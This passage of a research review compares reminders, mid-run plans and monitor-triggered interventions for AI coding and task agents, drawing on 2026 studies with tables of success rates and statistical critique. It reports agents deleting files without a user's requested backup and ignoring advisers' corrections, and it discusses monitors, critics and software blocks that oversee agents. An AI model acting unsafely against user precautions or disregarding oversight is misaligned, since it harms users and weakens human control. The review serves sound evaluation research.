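None of these experiments inserts a reminder late in a long history, where the theory predicts the largest benefit. *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes much closer. In each of its 103 tasks, a user asks for a risky action with a precaution attached, such as backing up a file before deleting it. The user then chats about unrelated matters for 56 to 160 messages, about 6,000 tokens, and finally asks the agent to resume the task. This request either restates the precaution or leaves it out. The original instruction remains in the context in both cases.

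GPT-5.5 completed the task unsafely in 1.0% of runs when the precaution was restated and in 12.4% when it wasn't. For four other large models, restating it lowered the rate from 8.9–9.7% to 0.2–2.9%. The restatement helped only when other text had separated the precaution from the action. When no chat came in between, GPT-5.5's rate was 1.0% with or without the restatement. So although a user who repeats the request without the precaution may seem to have dropped it, that alone doesn't explain the result.

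Shen and colleagues also compared several remedies on a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, in the condition where the user doesn't restate the precaution.

| Added help | Safe completions | Unsafe completions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0% | 31.1% |
| General reminder to follow all earlier requirements | 50.5% | 28.0% |
| The specific rule, restored to the request | 76.3% | 4.3% |
| A software check before each action | 77.1% | 2.1% |
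| The restored rule and the software check | 81.2% | 1.9% |

The general reminder changed the results by no more than they varied between repetitions, while the specific rule made a very large difference. At least for this model, the difficulty seems to be finding the relevant rule, and telling the agent to look for it isn't enough. A reminder system therefore has to find the rule for the agent. Here, one model call extracts the rule when the user first states it, and another decides whether it applies to a later request.

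### Reminders over longer runs

*Remember When It Matters* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests a second model that follows the agent's run, keeps notes, and at fixed intervals either sends a short reminder or stays silent. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the second model, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score rose from 37.6% to 45.9% on Terminal-Bench and from 55.0% to 61.8% on τ²-Bench, where agents deal with simulated customers under a company's rules. Selective reminders also worked better than reminders at every opportunity, which is consistent with Replit's experience.

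These are success rates on whole tasks, which the other studies mostly don't report. However, the reminders covered failed commands and diagnoses of errors as well as instructions, so some of them were closer to corrections. The model writing them was also stronger than the one receiving them. When Opus 4.6 both wrote and received the reminders, the gains were only 2.4 and 2.5 points. On Terminal-Bench, a gain of that size is about two of the 89 tasks. Stronger agents may need fewer reminders. Replit likewise expects later models to handle many instructions at once and to depend less on outside guidance.

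Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, question whether drift keeps growing in the first place. They studied models playing the customer in service conversations, and measured drift as the divergence *D*ₜ between a model's predicted next words and those of GPT-4.1 at turn *t*. Without reminders, *D*ₜ fluctuated around a stable level. To estimate that level, they fitted the change from one turn to the next as

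*D*ₜ₊₁ − *D*ₜ = *a* + *bD*ₜ,

which is zero at *D*\* = −*a*/*b*. When *b* is negative, as it was in every fit, high values tend to fall back.

Restating the customer's goal at turns 4 and 7 reduced average divergence by 6% to 12% in three models. Another model scored how well the replies fitted the customer's goal and character on a five-point scale, and those scores rose by 0.5 to 0.7. But the estimated level at which divergence stabilized for Llama 3.1 70B rose slightly, from 14.8 to 15.7, and elsewhere the paper reports that model's gain in judged quality as only 0.2. Agreement with GPT-4.1 is also an indirect measure, and the experiment doesn't show whether the customers achieved their goals.

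### One rule on three schedules

Suppose the rule is "never delete data without asking", each step adds about 1,000 tokens to the context, and the agent is about to delete a database table at step 47.

If the rule appears only at step 0, about 46,000 tokens separate it from the decision. The agent may still obey it, but nothing in the recent text reminds the agent of the rule.

If a program repeats the rule every ten steps, the latest copy is about 6,000 tokens back. This is better, though Shen and colleagues saw violations rise at roughly that distance. The program works without analyzing the run, and one short sentence adds very few tokens. But with fifty rules on the same schedule, the agent would regularly receive a block of text that mostly doesn't apply, which Replit found counterproductive.

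If the rule appears only when the agent proposes a delete command, the agent reads it while deciding whether to delete. This requires a more complex program, which has to recognise the many forms of deletion, including a script that overwrites a file, and hold the command back while the agent reads the reminder and chooses again. Although the message is worded as a reminder, it is also a correction, because it responds to something the agent has just tried to do. The agent can reasonably infer that its command was a mistake. None of the experiments above compares this schedule with the ten-step one using the same wording for the rule.

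On all three schedules, the agent can read the rule and delete the table anyway. Small risks add up over repeated opportunities, as they do over many rules. If each opportunity carries an independent 1% risk of a violation, the chance of at least one violation is about 10% after ten opportunities and 63% after a hundred.

A hard block, by contrast, refuses to run the delete command until the software has a record of the user's approval, whatever the agent has read or decided. The software can also ask the user for that approval itself. Similarly, the software check that Shen and colleagues tested made the missing backup and then allowed the deletion, which helps explain why safe completions rose instead of falling. With the check alone, 2.1% of runs still ended unsafely. A block can only stop actions it recognises, and this one relied on a language model to turn the user's sentence into a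 rule the software could apply and to decide later whether the rule was relevant.

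## Corrections that use what the run has revealed

A reminder can only repeat what somebody knew before the run. The main argument for correcting an agent while it works concerns what nobody knew then, and it has three premises:

- The run produces information that nobody had at the start, such as which function causes the error.
- Someone can turn this information into better advice than the agent would have given itself.
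- The agent can act on the advice when it arrives.

Coding agents spend much of a run finding out how a project works, so runs clearly produce new information, but an adviser may not be able to make better use of it than the agent can. The agent has already read everything in its own run, so an adviser who reads the same text has to notice something the agent missed.

### One plan before the first edit

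Patel, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *PAUSE*, tested this argument by sending the agent a single message per run. They first examined 500 recorded runs on SWE-bench Verified by Qwen3-coder, a small open model. The agent tried to edit the project's source code in 476 of them, and the median first attempt came 60% of the way through the run. Until then, the agent had mostly read files, run commands and tried to reproduce the bug. So at the first edit, the context already holds a lot of evidence, and the agent has not yet changed the source code based on a mistaken diagnosis.

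In a live run, PAUSE works as follows:

1. A program checks each action that the agent proposes. It lets the agent read files, run commands and write scratch scripts.
2. When the agent first asks to edit one of the project's source files, the program blocks the edit.
3. A second model, the Planner, receives the issue and a transcript of the run so far. It doesn't see the blocked edit, and it has no tools with which to look anything up.
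4. The Planner writes one repair plan, which names the likely cause, the code to change and the intended fix.
5. The program adds the plan to the agent's context as a user message. The agent continues with its history and files intact, and it may depart from the plan. PAUSE does not intervene again.

The Planner never sees the hidden tests or the original developers' fix, so its plan is external feedback without an oracle.

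The main comparison used Qwen3-coder as the agent and GPT-5.6 Sol as the Planner in SWE-agent, a program that gives a model tools for working on code. Patel and colleagues also used the same adviser to test two methods that can intervene repeatedly. LivePlan, from *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026), calls the adviser when fixed rules detect trouble. The overseer from SICA, a 2025 coding agent, reviews the run at intervals.

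| Method | Verified: tasks solved | Verified: cost of advice | Multilingual: tasks solved | Multilingual: cost of advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 50.2% | none | 28.3% | none |
| LivePlan | 61.8% | $26 | 39.3% | $16 |
| PAUSE | 65.0% | $26 | 43.0% | $24 |
| SICA overseer | 67.6% | $232 | 44.3% | $160 |

One plan per run raised the success rate by almost 15 points on both benchmarks. Planning cost about five cents per Verified task, and the agent itself used slightly fewer tokens than it did without help.

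The results don't establish the abstract's claim that PAUSE is more effective than rule-based monitoring. Its lead over LivePlan was 3.2 points on Verified (*p* = 0.11, meaning that equally good methods would differ by at least this much about one time in nine) and 3.7 points on Multilingual (*p* = 0.18). SICA's lead over PAUSE was 2.6 points (*p* = 0.18) and 1.3 points (*p* = 0.71). None of these differences is statistically significant, and each method had only one attempt per task. The cost difference is much clearer. SICA spent seven to nine times as much on advice as PAUSE, and its agent used about twice as many tokens.

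The gain also depended on the program around the model. PAUSE raised the success rate on Verified from 45.4% to 62.2% in a second program, OpenHands, but only from 37.0% to 43.0% in a third, Pi. In Pi, the agent sometimes changed source files through shell commands, which PAUSE does not recognise as edits, so the agent received no plan. Patel and colleagues did not measure how often this happened.

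### Who writes the plan

To see what produced the gain, Patel and colleagues restored 223 failed Qwen3-coder runs to the agent's last explicit thought before its first source edit. They then inserted a message and let the agent continue with its remaining steps. Only the message differed between conditions.

| Message | Runs rescued, of 223 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 4.0% |
| Prompt to reconsider the last thought | 13 | 5.8% |
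| Plan from the agent's own model | 12 | 5.4% |
| Plan from Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 22 | 9.9% |
| Plan from Gemini 3.8 Flash | 31 | 13.9% |
| Plan from GPT-5.6 Sol | 79 | 35.4% |

Stopping the agent and asking it to think again barely helped. A separate copy of Qwen3-coder was given the same task and evidence as GPT-5.6 Sol, at the same point in the run, but its plans rescued only three more runs than sending no message.

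An agent can follow initial instructions only as well as its own ability allows, which is a weak point in the case for front-loading. The Planner had no information that the agent lacked, so an initial prompt could have told the agent to write a repair plan before its first edit. But Qwen3-coder could not write plans as good as GPT-5.6 Sol's.

A second agent, Devstral-small, showed a similar pattern on 174 failed runs. It recovered in 8.0% of them without a message, 11.5% with plans from its own model and 30.5% with plans from GPT-5.6 Sol. Slightly fewer runs recovered with plans from Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite than with no plan. Across all 500 Verified tasks, plans from another small model, Qwen3-30B-Thinking, lowered Qwen3-coder's overall success rate by about two points because they spoiled more successful runs than they rescued failed ones.

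The size of the benefit therefore depends on how much more capable the adviser is than the agent. Liu and colleagues say that intervention is useful only if the adviser is stronger, and they chose their pairs of models accordingly. On the Python tasks of SWE-Bench Pro, LivePlan added 12.3 points for DeepSeek-V3, which had solved 22% of the tasks alone, and 15.2 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had solved 13%. It added only 5.5 points for MiniMax-M2.5, which had solved 52.5% alone but also had a different adviser.

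Anthropic sells a similar arrangement, in which the agent decides when to consult a stronger model. Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* (2026) reports that advice from Opus raised the score of Haiku, a small model, from 19.7% to 41.2% on BrowseComp, a test of web research. Sonnet, a more capable model, gained 2.7 points on SWE-bench Multilingual. Comparing these gains gives a rough guide at best, because the benchmarks differ and Sonnet used extended reasoning only when it worked alone. But according to Anthropic's developer documentation, *Advisor tool*, the benefit does shrink as the agent's ability approaches the adviser's. Someone whose agent is already the strongest available model should not expect gains like those of Qwen3-coder.

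If the stronger model supplies most of the gain, the usual reason not to give it the whole job is cost. *Ask Your Advisor* (Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues, 2026) compared the options on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Gemini 3 Flash solved 18% alone and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62% alone. Flash with occasional advice from Pro solved 48%, for about half the cost of using Pro throughout. That is good value for some purposes, but anyone who needs the most tasks solved would still choose Pro.

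### What the adviser gets from the run

PAUSE does not show how much the Planner relied on the investigation, because GPT-5.6 Sol never wrote a plan from the issue alone. Some of its plans might have been just as good without the investigation. The issues and their fixes are also public, and Patel and colleagues could not rule out that the Planner had seen some of them in training.

In a comparison that tests this indirectly, they restored the failed runs to an earlier point, after 20% of the actions, and had GPT-5.6 Sol write new plans from the shorter record. On the 161 tasks with a result for every position tested, the early plans rescued 43 runs and the plans from the usual point rescued 56. This difference is consistent with the investigation helping, but it could be chance (*p* = 0.12 on a larger set of 207 tasks). The early plans still did fairly well, which suggests that a strong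 Planner may need only part of the investigation, or little of it.

When the Planner used information from the run, it seems to have relied more on files and command output than on the agent's interpretation of them. In OpenHands, hiding the agent's explicit thoughts from the Planner raised the number of solved tasks from 311 to 318, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Sowietzki and colleagues come closer to comparing advice based on the agent's work so far with advice given without it. When their agent consulted the adviser only once, at the first opportunity, it solved 24% of the SWE-bench tasks, six percentage points more than without advice. The adviser then had little to read beyond the task description. Consulting it at each of the first four opportunities raised the success rate to 34%. Under a rule learned from earlier runs, the agent consulted the adviser 2.8 times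 per run on average and solved 48% of the tasks at nearly the same cost.

More than half of the consultations under the learned rule came just before the agent delivered its finished work. At that point, an adviser can check an attempted repair for faults, which it couldn't do at the start of the run. This is probably the best evidence here that a run produces information that can improve advice, although it comes from 50 tasks and one pair of models.

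Anthropic's suggested prompt for coding similarly tells agents to look around first and then consult the adviser before their first edit, the same point at which PAUSE intervenes. In some tests, a reminder prompted agents to consult the adviser at turn 2 on tasks where they normally first did so at turn 7 or later. Performance on those tasks was 3 to 4 points lower. Anthropic warns that such early calls give the adviser little context and can replace a better-timed call.

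Liu and colleagues compared two versions of LivePlan that used the same rules for detecting trouble but differed in the messages they could send. In one version, the monitor could send only prewritten messages, such as a suggestion to stop exploring and start editing. In the full version, an adviser could write specific advice based on the issue and the recent steps. DeepSeek-V3 solved 21.8% of tasks without either kind of message, 25.0% with the prewritten messages and 34.1% with the specific advice. The corresponding figures for Gemini 2.5 Flash were 13.2%, 18.9% and 28.4%.

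Most of LivePlan's benefit thus came from advice written during the run. The adviser might have been able to write some of that advice from the issue alone, because it had read the issue and was a stronger model than the agent.

### Whether the agent can act on the advice

Patel and colleagues tested whether even excellent advice can come too late for an agent to change course. For each of 97 pairs of runs on the same task, they took the reasoning from the successful run and inserted it into the failed one, just before the first source edit. Given three attempts per pair, the agent succeeded at least once in 64 pairs and all three times in 41. Most failed runs were therefore still recoverable at that point, but in about a third of the pairs the agent failed every attempt, even with reasoning that had led to success elsewhere.

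Agents also disregard advice. With Sowietzki and colleagues' learned rule for when to consult an adviser, this became the most common reason for failure on SWE-bench, accounting for 58% of the remaining failures. Better timing had reduced other kinds of failure, mostly a lack of proper checking, but it could not make the agent follow the advice.

*What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (Lim, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent can carry out a strategy it would not have chosen. The agents in the study had ten hours to improve a small language model by training it further. In a large collection of recorded runs, such agents changed strategy in only 74 of 3,557 transitions from one training experiment to the next.

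The researchers took one finished run for each of three benchmarks and compared three ways of continuing it from a point partway through. In every run, the agent, Claude Opus 4.6, had been training the model on worked examples. The first continuation was what the agent had originally done next. In the second, the researchers told the agent to reconsider its strategy. In the third, they told it to switch to a named alternative built around reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers.

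| Benchmark | Agent's own continuation | Told to reconsider | Told which strategy to use |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 47.8% | 48.0% | 65.2% |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 52.0% | 31.7% | 62.8% |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 0 of 30 | 1 of 30 | 2 of 30 |

The agent kept its strategy every time it was told only to reconsider. Similarly, in PAUSE, a prompt to reconsider rescued few runs, while a strong plan rescued many. In both cases the agent needed to be told what to do instead.

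The comparison is biased in the human adviser's favor because Lim and colleagues chose the branching points and alternative strategies after the original runs had finished, when they already knew that the agent's own approach would stall. An adviser watching a live run wouldn't know that. They also did only one run per benchmark, the GSM8K score for the reconsidering agent comes from a subset of 150 problems, and the AIME differences are too small to support any conclusion.

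The advice may not have had to wait, either. A person could have recommended reinforcement learning at the outset, and in separate AIME runs a reviewer did. The agent accepted it, reached its best score early, and then kept adjusting the new method without further improvement. The initial instruction changed which strategy the agent stuck to, but someone would still have had to notice when that strategy stopped working.

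### When the plan arrives

Patel and colleagues also gave the same GPT-5.6 Sol plans, written from the earlier failed investigations, to agents starting a new run without the earlier history or files. These agents solved 81 of the 223 tasks, compared with 79 for agents that received the plans in the middle of the old runs. Across all 500 tasks, the success rates were 58.6% with a fresh start and 58.2% with the resumed run.

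Once a good plan existed, then, it made little difference to the final result whether the agent received it at the start of a new run or partway through the old one. The main advantage of resuming was economy. On the 223 tasks, starting afresh took twice as many calls to the agent's model and 22% more tokens. (This leaves out the cost of the original run, which both options need in order to produce the plan.)

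But the fresh and resumed agents differed in more than when they received the plan. The fresh agents had a full budget of steps, while the resumed agents had only what was left. A fresh start can also help by itself, because an agent that fails once may succeed on a second try. In a separate set of unaided runs in OpenHands, Qwen3-coder solved 20.6% of these same 223 tasks, or about 46, while agents resumed without a plan had solved only nine.

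By that reckoning, the plans added about 70 successes to the resumed runs and perhaps 35 to the fresh ones. This is a rough estimate because the separate runs used less than half as many tokens across the benchmark as the original ones and may have had different settings. Still, the totals could be nearly equal either because a plan helps as much at the start of a run as in the middle, or because it helps more in the middle and a fresh start helps for other reasons.

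Other plans have worked less well at the start of a new run. Liu and colleagues tested SAGE, a method in which a stronger model reads a finished run and writes a new plan for a second attempt. Compared with the original agent, the success rate fell by 3.0 points for DeepSeek-V3 and 2.1 for MiniMax-M2.5, and rose by 5.0 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Many of SAGE's plans gave precise but false details. One referred to a file that did not exist, and the agent spent its first ten steps looking for it. The difference from PAUSE's results is probably due more to the quality of the plans than to when the agent received them, though the studies also used different planners and benchmarks.

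Patel and colleagues found no clearly better point in the old run at which to intervene. Plans made at their usual point, after 20% of the actions, rescued 56 of the 161 shared tasks. Plans made after 90% rescued 50, as did plans made immediately before the first edit, but neither difference from the usual point is significant. At 90% the Planner could read almost the whole failed run, but the agent had already changed the code, so the plan might first have to undo those changes. These two effects may have roughly cancelled out.

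The Planner wrote a different plan at each of these points, so both the content and the moment varied. Both also varied in the clearest apparent evidence for timing. Sowietzki and colleagues had a version of their system consult the adviser at random moments, 2.5 times per run on average. It solved 28% of the SWE-bench tasks, 20 percentage points less than the version with the learned rule, though it consulted the adviser only slightly less often. On Terminal-Bench the gap was just 4 points. In both versions, the adviser wrote fresh advice from whatever it could read at the time, so a well-chosen moment may have given it more information to use.

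### The missing experiment

None of these studies takes advice drawn from a run and varies only when the agent receives it. One could do so as follows:

1. Let an agent investigate a task until its first source edit, and have a stronger model write a plan from the transcript.
2. Start fresh runs of the same task with the same model and the same total budget of steps.
3. Insert the saved plan, word for word, at the start of some runs, after a fixed number of steps in others, and at the first source edit in the rest. Leave a further set without a plan.
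4. Repeat each version several times, since an unaided agent can fail on one attempt and succeed on the next.

Adding plans that the stronger model wrote from the issue alone would show what the investigation contributes. Adding plans from the agent's own model would show what the stronger adviser contributes. If the saved plan worked equally well whenever the agent received it, mid-run correction would be useful mainly because the plan can't be written any earlier. If it worked better at the first edit, this might be because the agent had already read the code the plan refers to.

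Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, did keep the wording the same, but for information that somebody could have supplied before the run. They removed one or more necessary details from each task, such as the required file format or the location of the data. They then supplied the missing details at one of five points, set relative to the usual length of a run with full instructions. The table gives the percentage of cases in which at least one of three attempts succeeded. MCP-Atlas is a benchmark of short tasks that require various software tools.

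| Benchmark and missing detail | Never supplied | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas, goal | 40 | 78 | 50 | 44 | 39 | 39 |
| MCP-Atlas, input | 33 | 46 | 36 | 36 | 32 | 25 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, goal | 46 | 86 | 81 | 67 | 81 | 71 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, input | 63 | 100 | 92 | 79 | 79 | 75 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, constraint | 56 | 81 | 74 | 74 | 74 | 68 |

Early delivery was best in every row, which supports putting known requirements in the initial prompt. The harm from delay varied a great deal. On MCP-Atlas, a clarified goal lost most of its value by 30% of the run and all of it by 70%. On SWE-Bench Pro, even information that arrived at 90% was better than none, perhaps because code is easier to revise than the results of a short chain of tool calls. These SWE-Bench Pro results contradict the abstract's claim that clarification after the midpoint is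 worse than never asking. Each row is based on only 18 to 31 combinations of task and model, so the smaller differences, such as the dip at 50% for SWE-Bench Pro goals, may well be noise.

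## How a correction can rescue one run and spoil another

Experiments that give advice only to failed runs can't show whether the advice does harm, because a failed run can't get any worse. A monitor watching a live run sends its messages before the outcome is known, so some will reach agents that were about to succeed, as a small model's plans did in the PAUSE experiments.

### The arithmetic of rescue and harm

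Qwen-3-8B, a small open model, attempted the same 100 questions from HotPotQA twice, once alone and once with a monitor that could intervene. The table gives the outcomes.

| | Fails with intervention | Succeeds with intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Fails alone | 35 | 7 |
| Succeeds alone | 11 | 47 |

Intervention rescued 7 runs and spoiled 11, so the number of correct answers fell from 58 to 54. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, who ran this comparison, describe such a table with three rates:

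- The failure rate *p* is the share of tasks that the agent fails alone, here 42%.
- The recovery rate *r* is the share of those failures that turn into successes, here 7 of 42, or 17%.
- The disruption rate *d* is the share of successes that turn into failures, here 11 of 58, or 19%.

Intervention therefore moves a share *p·r* of all tasks from failure to success and a share (1 − *p*)·*d* the other way. The change in the success rate is

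Δ = *p·r* − (1 − *p*)·*d*,

which here is 7% − 11% = −4%. Intervention helps only if *p·r* is larger than (1 − *p*)·*d*, and collecting the terms in *p* turns this into

*p* > *d*/(*r* + *d*).

With the rates above, the threshold is 53%, but this agent failed only 42% of the time. If the questions had been harder and it had failed 70% of the time, the same rates would have produced a gain of 6 points.

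Vasudev and colleagues recommend estimating the rates in a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks before switching a monitor on. In their own pilot of 50 ALFWorld tasks, Qwen-3-8B failed 89% of the time without intervention, and they estimated *r* at 12% and *d* at 56%. The threshold is therefore 0.56/(0.12 + 0.56), or 82%. The failure rate is above this, so intervention should raise the success rate by 0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56, or about 4.5 points. An intervention that spoils more than half of the otherwise successful runs can still raise the overall success rate if there are few such runs.

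The formula recombines the counts in the table, so apart from rounding, it must match the 4.7-point gain measured in the pilot that supplied them. It becomes a forecast when someone applies the pilot's rates to other tasks, and then it depends on both rates staying the same. On the full set of 202 ALFWorld tasks, the agent failed 94% of the time. With the pilot's rates, the formula predicts a gain of 8 points, but the actual gains were between 1.1 and 2.8. One likely reason for the overestimate is that only successful runs provide information about *d*, and an agent that succeeds 11% of the time produces five or six of them in 50 tasks.

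### An accurate critic that made agents worse

The monitor in these experiments was a critic with 0.6 billion parameters, tiny by current standards. Vasudev and colleagues trained it on 7,636 steps from runs on HotPotQA and GAIA, each labelled with the final outcome of its run. The critic therefore learned to predict whether a run would fail rather than to identify the step that went wrong.

On tasks it had not seen in training, the critic had an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.94. This is the probability that the critic rates a random step from a failed run as more likely to fail than a random step from a successful run. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

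When the critic put the probability of failure above 60%, the program intervened in one of two ways. Rollback undid the agent's latest action, restored the environment and let the agent try again. Append let the action stand and added a warning that the critic predicted failure and that the agent should reconsider. Each agent had 15 actions per task, and the program could intervene up to three times. The researchers tested both methods with the critic's raw probabilities and with probabilities adjusted to better match how often runs failed, making four versions in all.

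| Benchmark | Agent | Success alone | Success with intervention, worst to best version |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA (100 tasks) | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 49.7–54.7% |
| | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 66.7–70.3% |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 34.7–38.5% |
| GAIA (30 tasks) | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | 8.9–14.5% |
| | GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | 23.3–31.1% |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | 12.2–16.7% |
| ALFWorld (202 tasks) | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | 6.9–8.6% |
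| | GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 13.4–15.8% |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | 15.3–16.6% |

On HotPotQA and GAIA, none of the 24 combinations of agent and version beat the agent alone. MiniMax-M2.1 lost at least 25 points on each benchmark. The other losses are less certain, because the experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least about 5 points on HotPotQA and 12 on GAIA.

The best result on ALFWorld was a gain of 2.8 points for Qwen-3-8B, or about six tasks out of 202. Vasudev and colleagues report *p* = 0.014 from a one-sided test for improvement. If that value was not adjusted for testing four versions, a standard correction would raise it to about 0.056. Their text also says that rollback gained 4.7 points on the full benchmark and that no version did harm there, but their results table shows a gain of 2.1 points for rollback and small losses in some versions for the other two agents.

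ALFWorld was the hard benchmark here partly because agents were limited to 15 actions, and some of its tasks take more than 50 steps. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) allowed 64 actions in *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, and Qwen3-14B completed 93 of the 106 tasks in their main set. So the failure rates at which intervention helped may reflect the step limit more than the difficulty of household tasks.

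### Why accuracy didn't help

AUROC measures how well the critic ranks steps, so a critic can score well and still raise too many alarms. In the runs behind the first table, the critic intervened three or more times on 78 of the 100 questions, although the agent alone had failed only 42. The agent had therefore answered at least 36 of those 78 correctly without help. Raising the alarm threshold from 60% to 70% improved the success rate from 51% to 54%, still below the 57% that the agent achieved alone, and higher thresholds did worse. Intervening equally often at random steps gave 49%, so the critic's timing added perhaps two to five points over chance. A 14-billion-parameter critic trained on the same data predicted failure no better than the small one.

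Vasudev and colleagues trace every disruption on HotPotQA to an intervention at step 0 or 1, in a run where the agent alone would have given the right answer immediately. Asked for a Cantonese slang term for Westerners, the agent had the answer, "gweilo", at once, but after three interventions it replied in Chinese characters, which didn't match the English term the question required. In another run the agent knew which *Roseanne* star appears in *Scream 2*, but an intervention made it search, the search triggered more interventions, and it ran out of steps without answering. The share of MiniMax-M2.1's runs that ended with no answer rose from 3.3% to 46.1%.

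Vasudev and colleagues advise against intervening in the first two steps and estimate that holding off would recover 2 to 3 points. This makes sense for questions that an agent can answer from memory, but it may not apply elsewhere. On ALFWorld, Qwen-3-8B gained nothing when interventions were delayed until late in the run. It solved 5.8% of tasks without intervention, 5.8% with late warnings and 4.3% with late rollback. Early intervention did harm on tasks where the agent's first idea was usually right, but it seems to have produced the gain on tasks where that idea was usually wrong.

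One objection is that the warning didn't tell the agent what was wrong, so the researchers tested two variations on HotPotQA. The first kept the intervention but removed the warning text. Success rose for one combination and fell for three, by 1 to 2.3 points, all within the range of chance. In the second, the agent's own model wrote a message based on the task and the flagged action. Qwen-3-8B's success rate rose from 49.7% with the standard warning to 54.0%, while MiniMax-M2.1's fell from 36.7% to 24.7%. Both stayed below their scores without intervention.

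This is weak evidence against informative feedback. In the template the paper prints, the richer message contains only an instruction to stop, the predicted probability of failure and a request for more careful thought. Vasudev and colleagues describe their two mechanisms as deliberately minimal, and they never tested a much stronger adviser, the factor that made the difference in PAUSE. Their results are best read as a warning about lightweight monitors that can detect trouble but can't provide useful advice.

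The agents are also far weaker than today's leading models, which may handle interruptions better. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) applies the same two-by-two table to web agents interrupted during a task. It counts 70 recoveries for Anthropic's Opus and 27 for a Mistral model. But the interruptions contained new requests from the user, so these counts don't show how either model would respond to a correction.

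### Choosing among finished runs

Instead of intervening, one can let the agent do the task more than once and choose the best result, which avoids disturbing a run that is going well. Vasudev and colleagues compared the most each approach could achieve on HotPotQA by using the known answers to make every decision perfectly.

| Agent | Alone | Rollback as tested | Rollback only in runs that would fail | Better of two runs |
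|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 54.7% | 64.7% | 68.0% |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 68.7% | 75.0% | 77.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 38.5% | 68.0% | 75.0% |

Even a critic that never raised a false alarm would have added only 4.0 to 7.7 points. Picking the better of two runs would have added 6.7 to 11.0. (The paper's text gives 11 to 17, which doesn't match its table.)

Rollback as tested fell short of these ceilings, which assume perfect aim, because it spoiled some runs that would have succeeded, so the gap gives an estimate of the damage. For MiniMax-M2.1, the gap was 29.5 points, or 46% of the questions the agent could answer alone. Rollback rescued only 11% of its failed runs, so the agent would have had to fail more than 81% of questions on its own for rollback to improve its success rate, and it failed 36%. The paper also reports counts of recoveries and disruptions, but they imply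 that intervention made little difference to MiniMax-M2.1 and helped the other two agents. Because this contradicts the success rates, the rates given here for rollback on HotPotQA come from the success rates rather than the counts.

In practice, someone has to choose the better run without knowing the answer. Vasudev and colleagues had the critic choose. When one run had succeeded and the other had failed, it picked the successful one in 7 of 11 cases for GLM-4.7 and 2 of 8 for Qwen-3-8B, which may be no better than chance. Two runs also cost about twice as much as one, and some tasks, such as issuing a refund, don't allow a second attempt. Choosing among finished runs should work best where a cheap and reliable check exists, as it often does for code.

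### Changes that would have happened anyway

When an agent happens to succeed on its second attempt, a simple two-by-two table counts a recovery even if the intervention did nothing.

If an agent solves a given task with probability *q*, then over two independent, unaided runs it fails the first and succeeds on the second with probability (1 − *q*)*q*. The reverse is equally likely. If *v* is the average of this probability over all tasks, an experimenter who treated the second run as the one with intervention would report a recovery rate of *v*/*p* and a disruption rate of *v*/(1 − *p*), though nobody had intervened.

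These false recoveries and disruptions cancel on average, so they don't bias the estimate of the net change. They do distort the separate rates. Putting them into the threshold gives

*d*/(*r* + *d*) = [*v*/(1 − *p*)] / [*v*/*p* + *v*/(1 − *p*)] = *p*.

A message with no effect therefore gives a threshold equal to the agent's own failure rate, *p*, and a ratio of *d* to *r* equal to *p*/(1 − *p*). For an agent that fails 89% of the time, that ratio is about 8 to 1. In the ALFWorld pilot it was less than 5 to 1. The pilot's disruption rate of 56% doesn't by itself show that intervention did damage, because an agent that succeeds one time in nine will often fail when it repeats a task. Vasudev and colleagues also advise choosing among finished runs whenever *d* is greater than *r*, but this rule would make even a message with no effect look harmful for any agent that fails more than half of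 its tasks.

Runs of the same agent can differ a lot by chance. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times each on SWE-bench Verified. The best and worst scores of the same agent differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. The variation persisted at temperature 0, a setting that should make a model always choose its most probable next word. One agent solved 34.4% of tasks per attempt on average. It solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts and 15.5% all five times, so the outcome varied between attempts for more than a third of the tasks. Runs usually diverged within the first 1% of their text. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that reliably detecting a true difference of two points typically takes nine runs of the whole benchmark for each version of the agent.

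*WatchPoint* (Yang, Yang and Liu, 2026) tests a program that inspects a faulty web application and sends its observations to the coding agent after a first attempt fails. The program sends nothing before then, so first attempts with and without it should be alike and serve as a natural control. Yet 11.5% of tasks passed in one condition and failed in the other, a figure made larger by a rule that skips the rest of a project after a task fails twice. After a failure, agents repaired 57.6% of the tasks with the program's observations and 45.1% with the test errors alone. Most of the recoveries therefore needed no diagnosis, and the remaining difference could be chance, since only 66 tasks were retried with the observations.

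The ceilings in *The Intervention Paradox* provide a rough control of the same kind. If picking the better of two unaided runs adds 11 points, then the first run fails and the second succeeds on about 11% of all questions, and the reverse happens on about as many. The table compares these rates with those for rollback on HotPotQA.

| Agent | Failures rescued by rollback | Failures rescued by a second run | Successes spoiled by rollback | Successes spoiled by a second run |
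|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 18% | 26% | 18% | 19% |
| GLM-4.7 | 16% | 23% | 9% | 10% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 11% | 31% | 46% | 17% |

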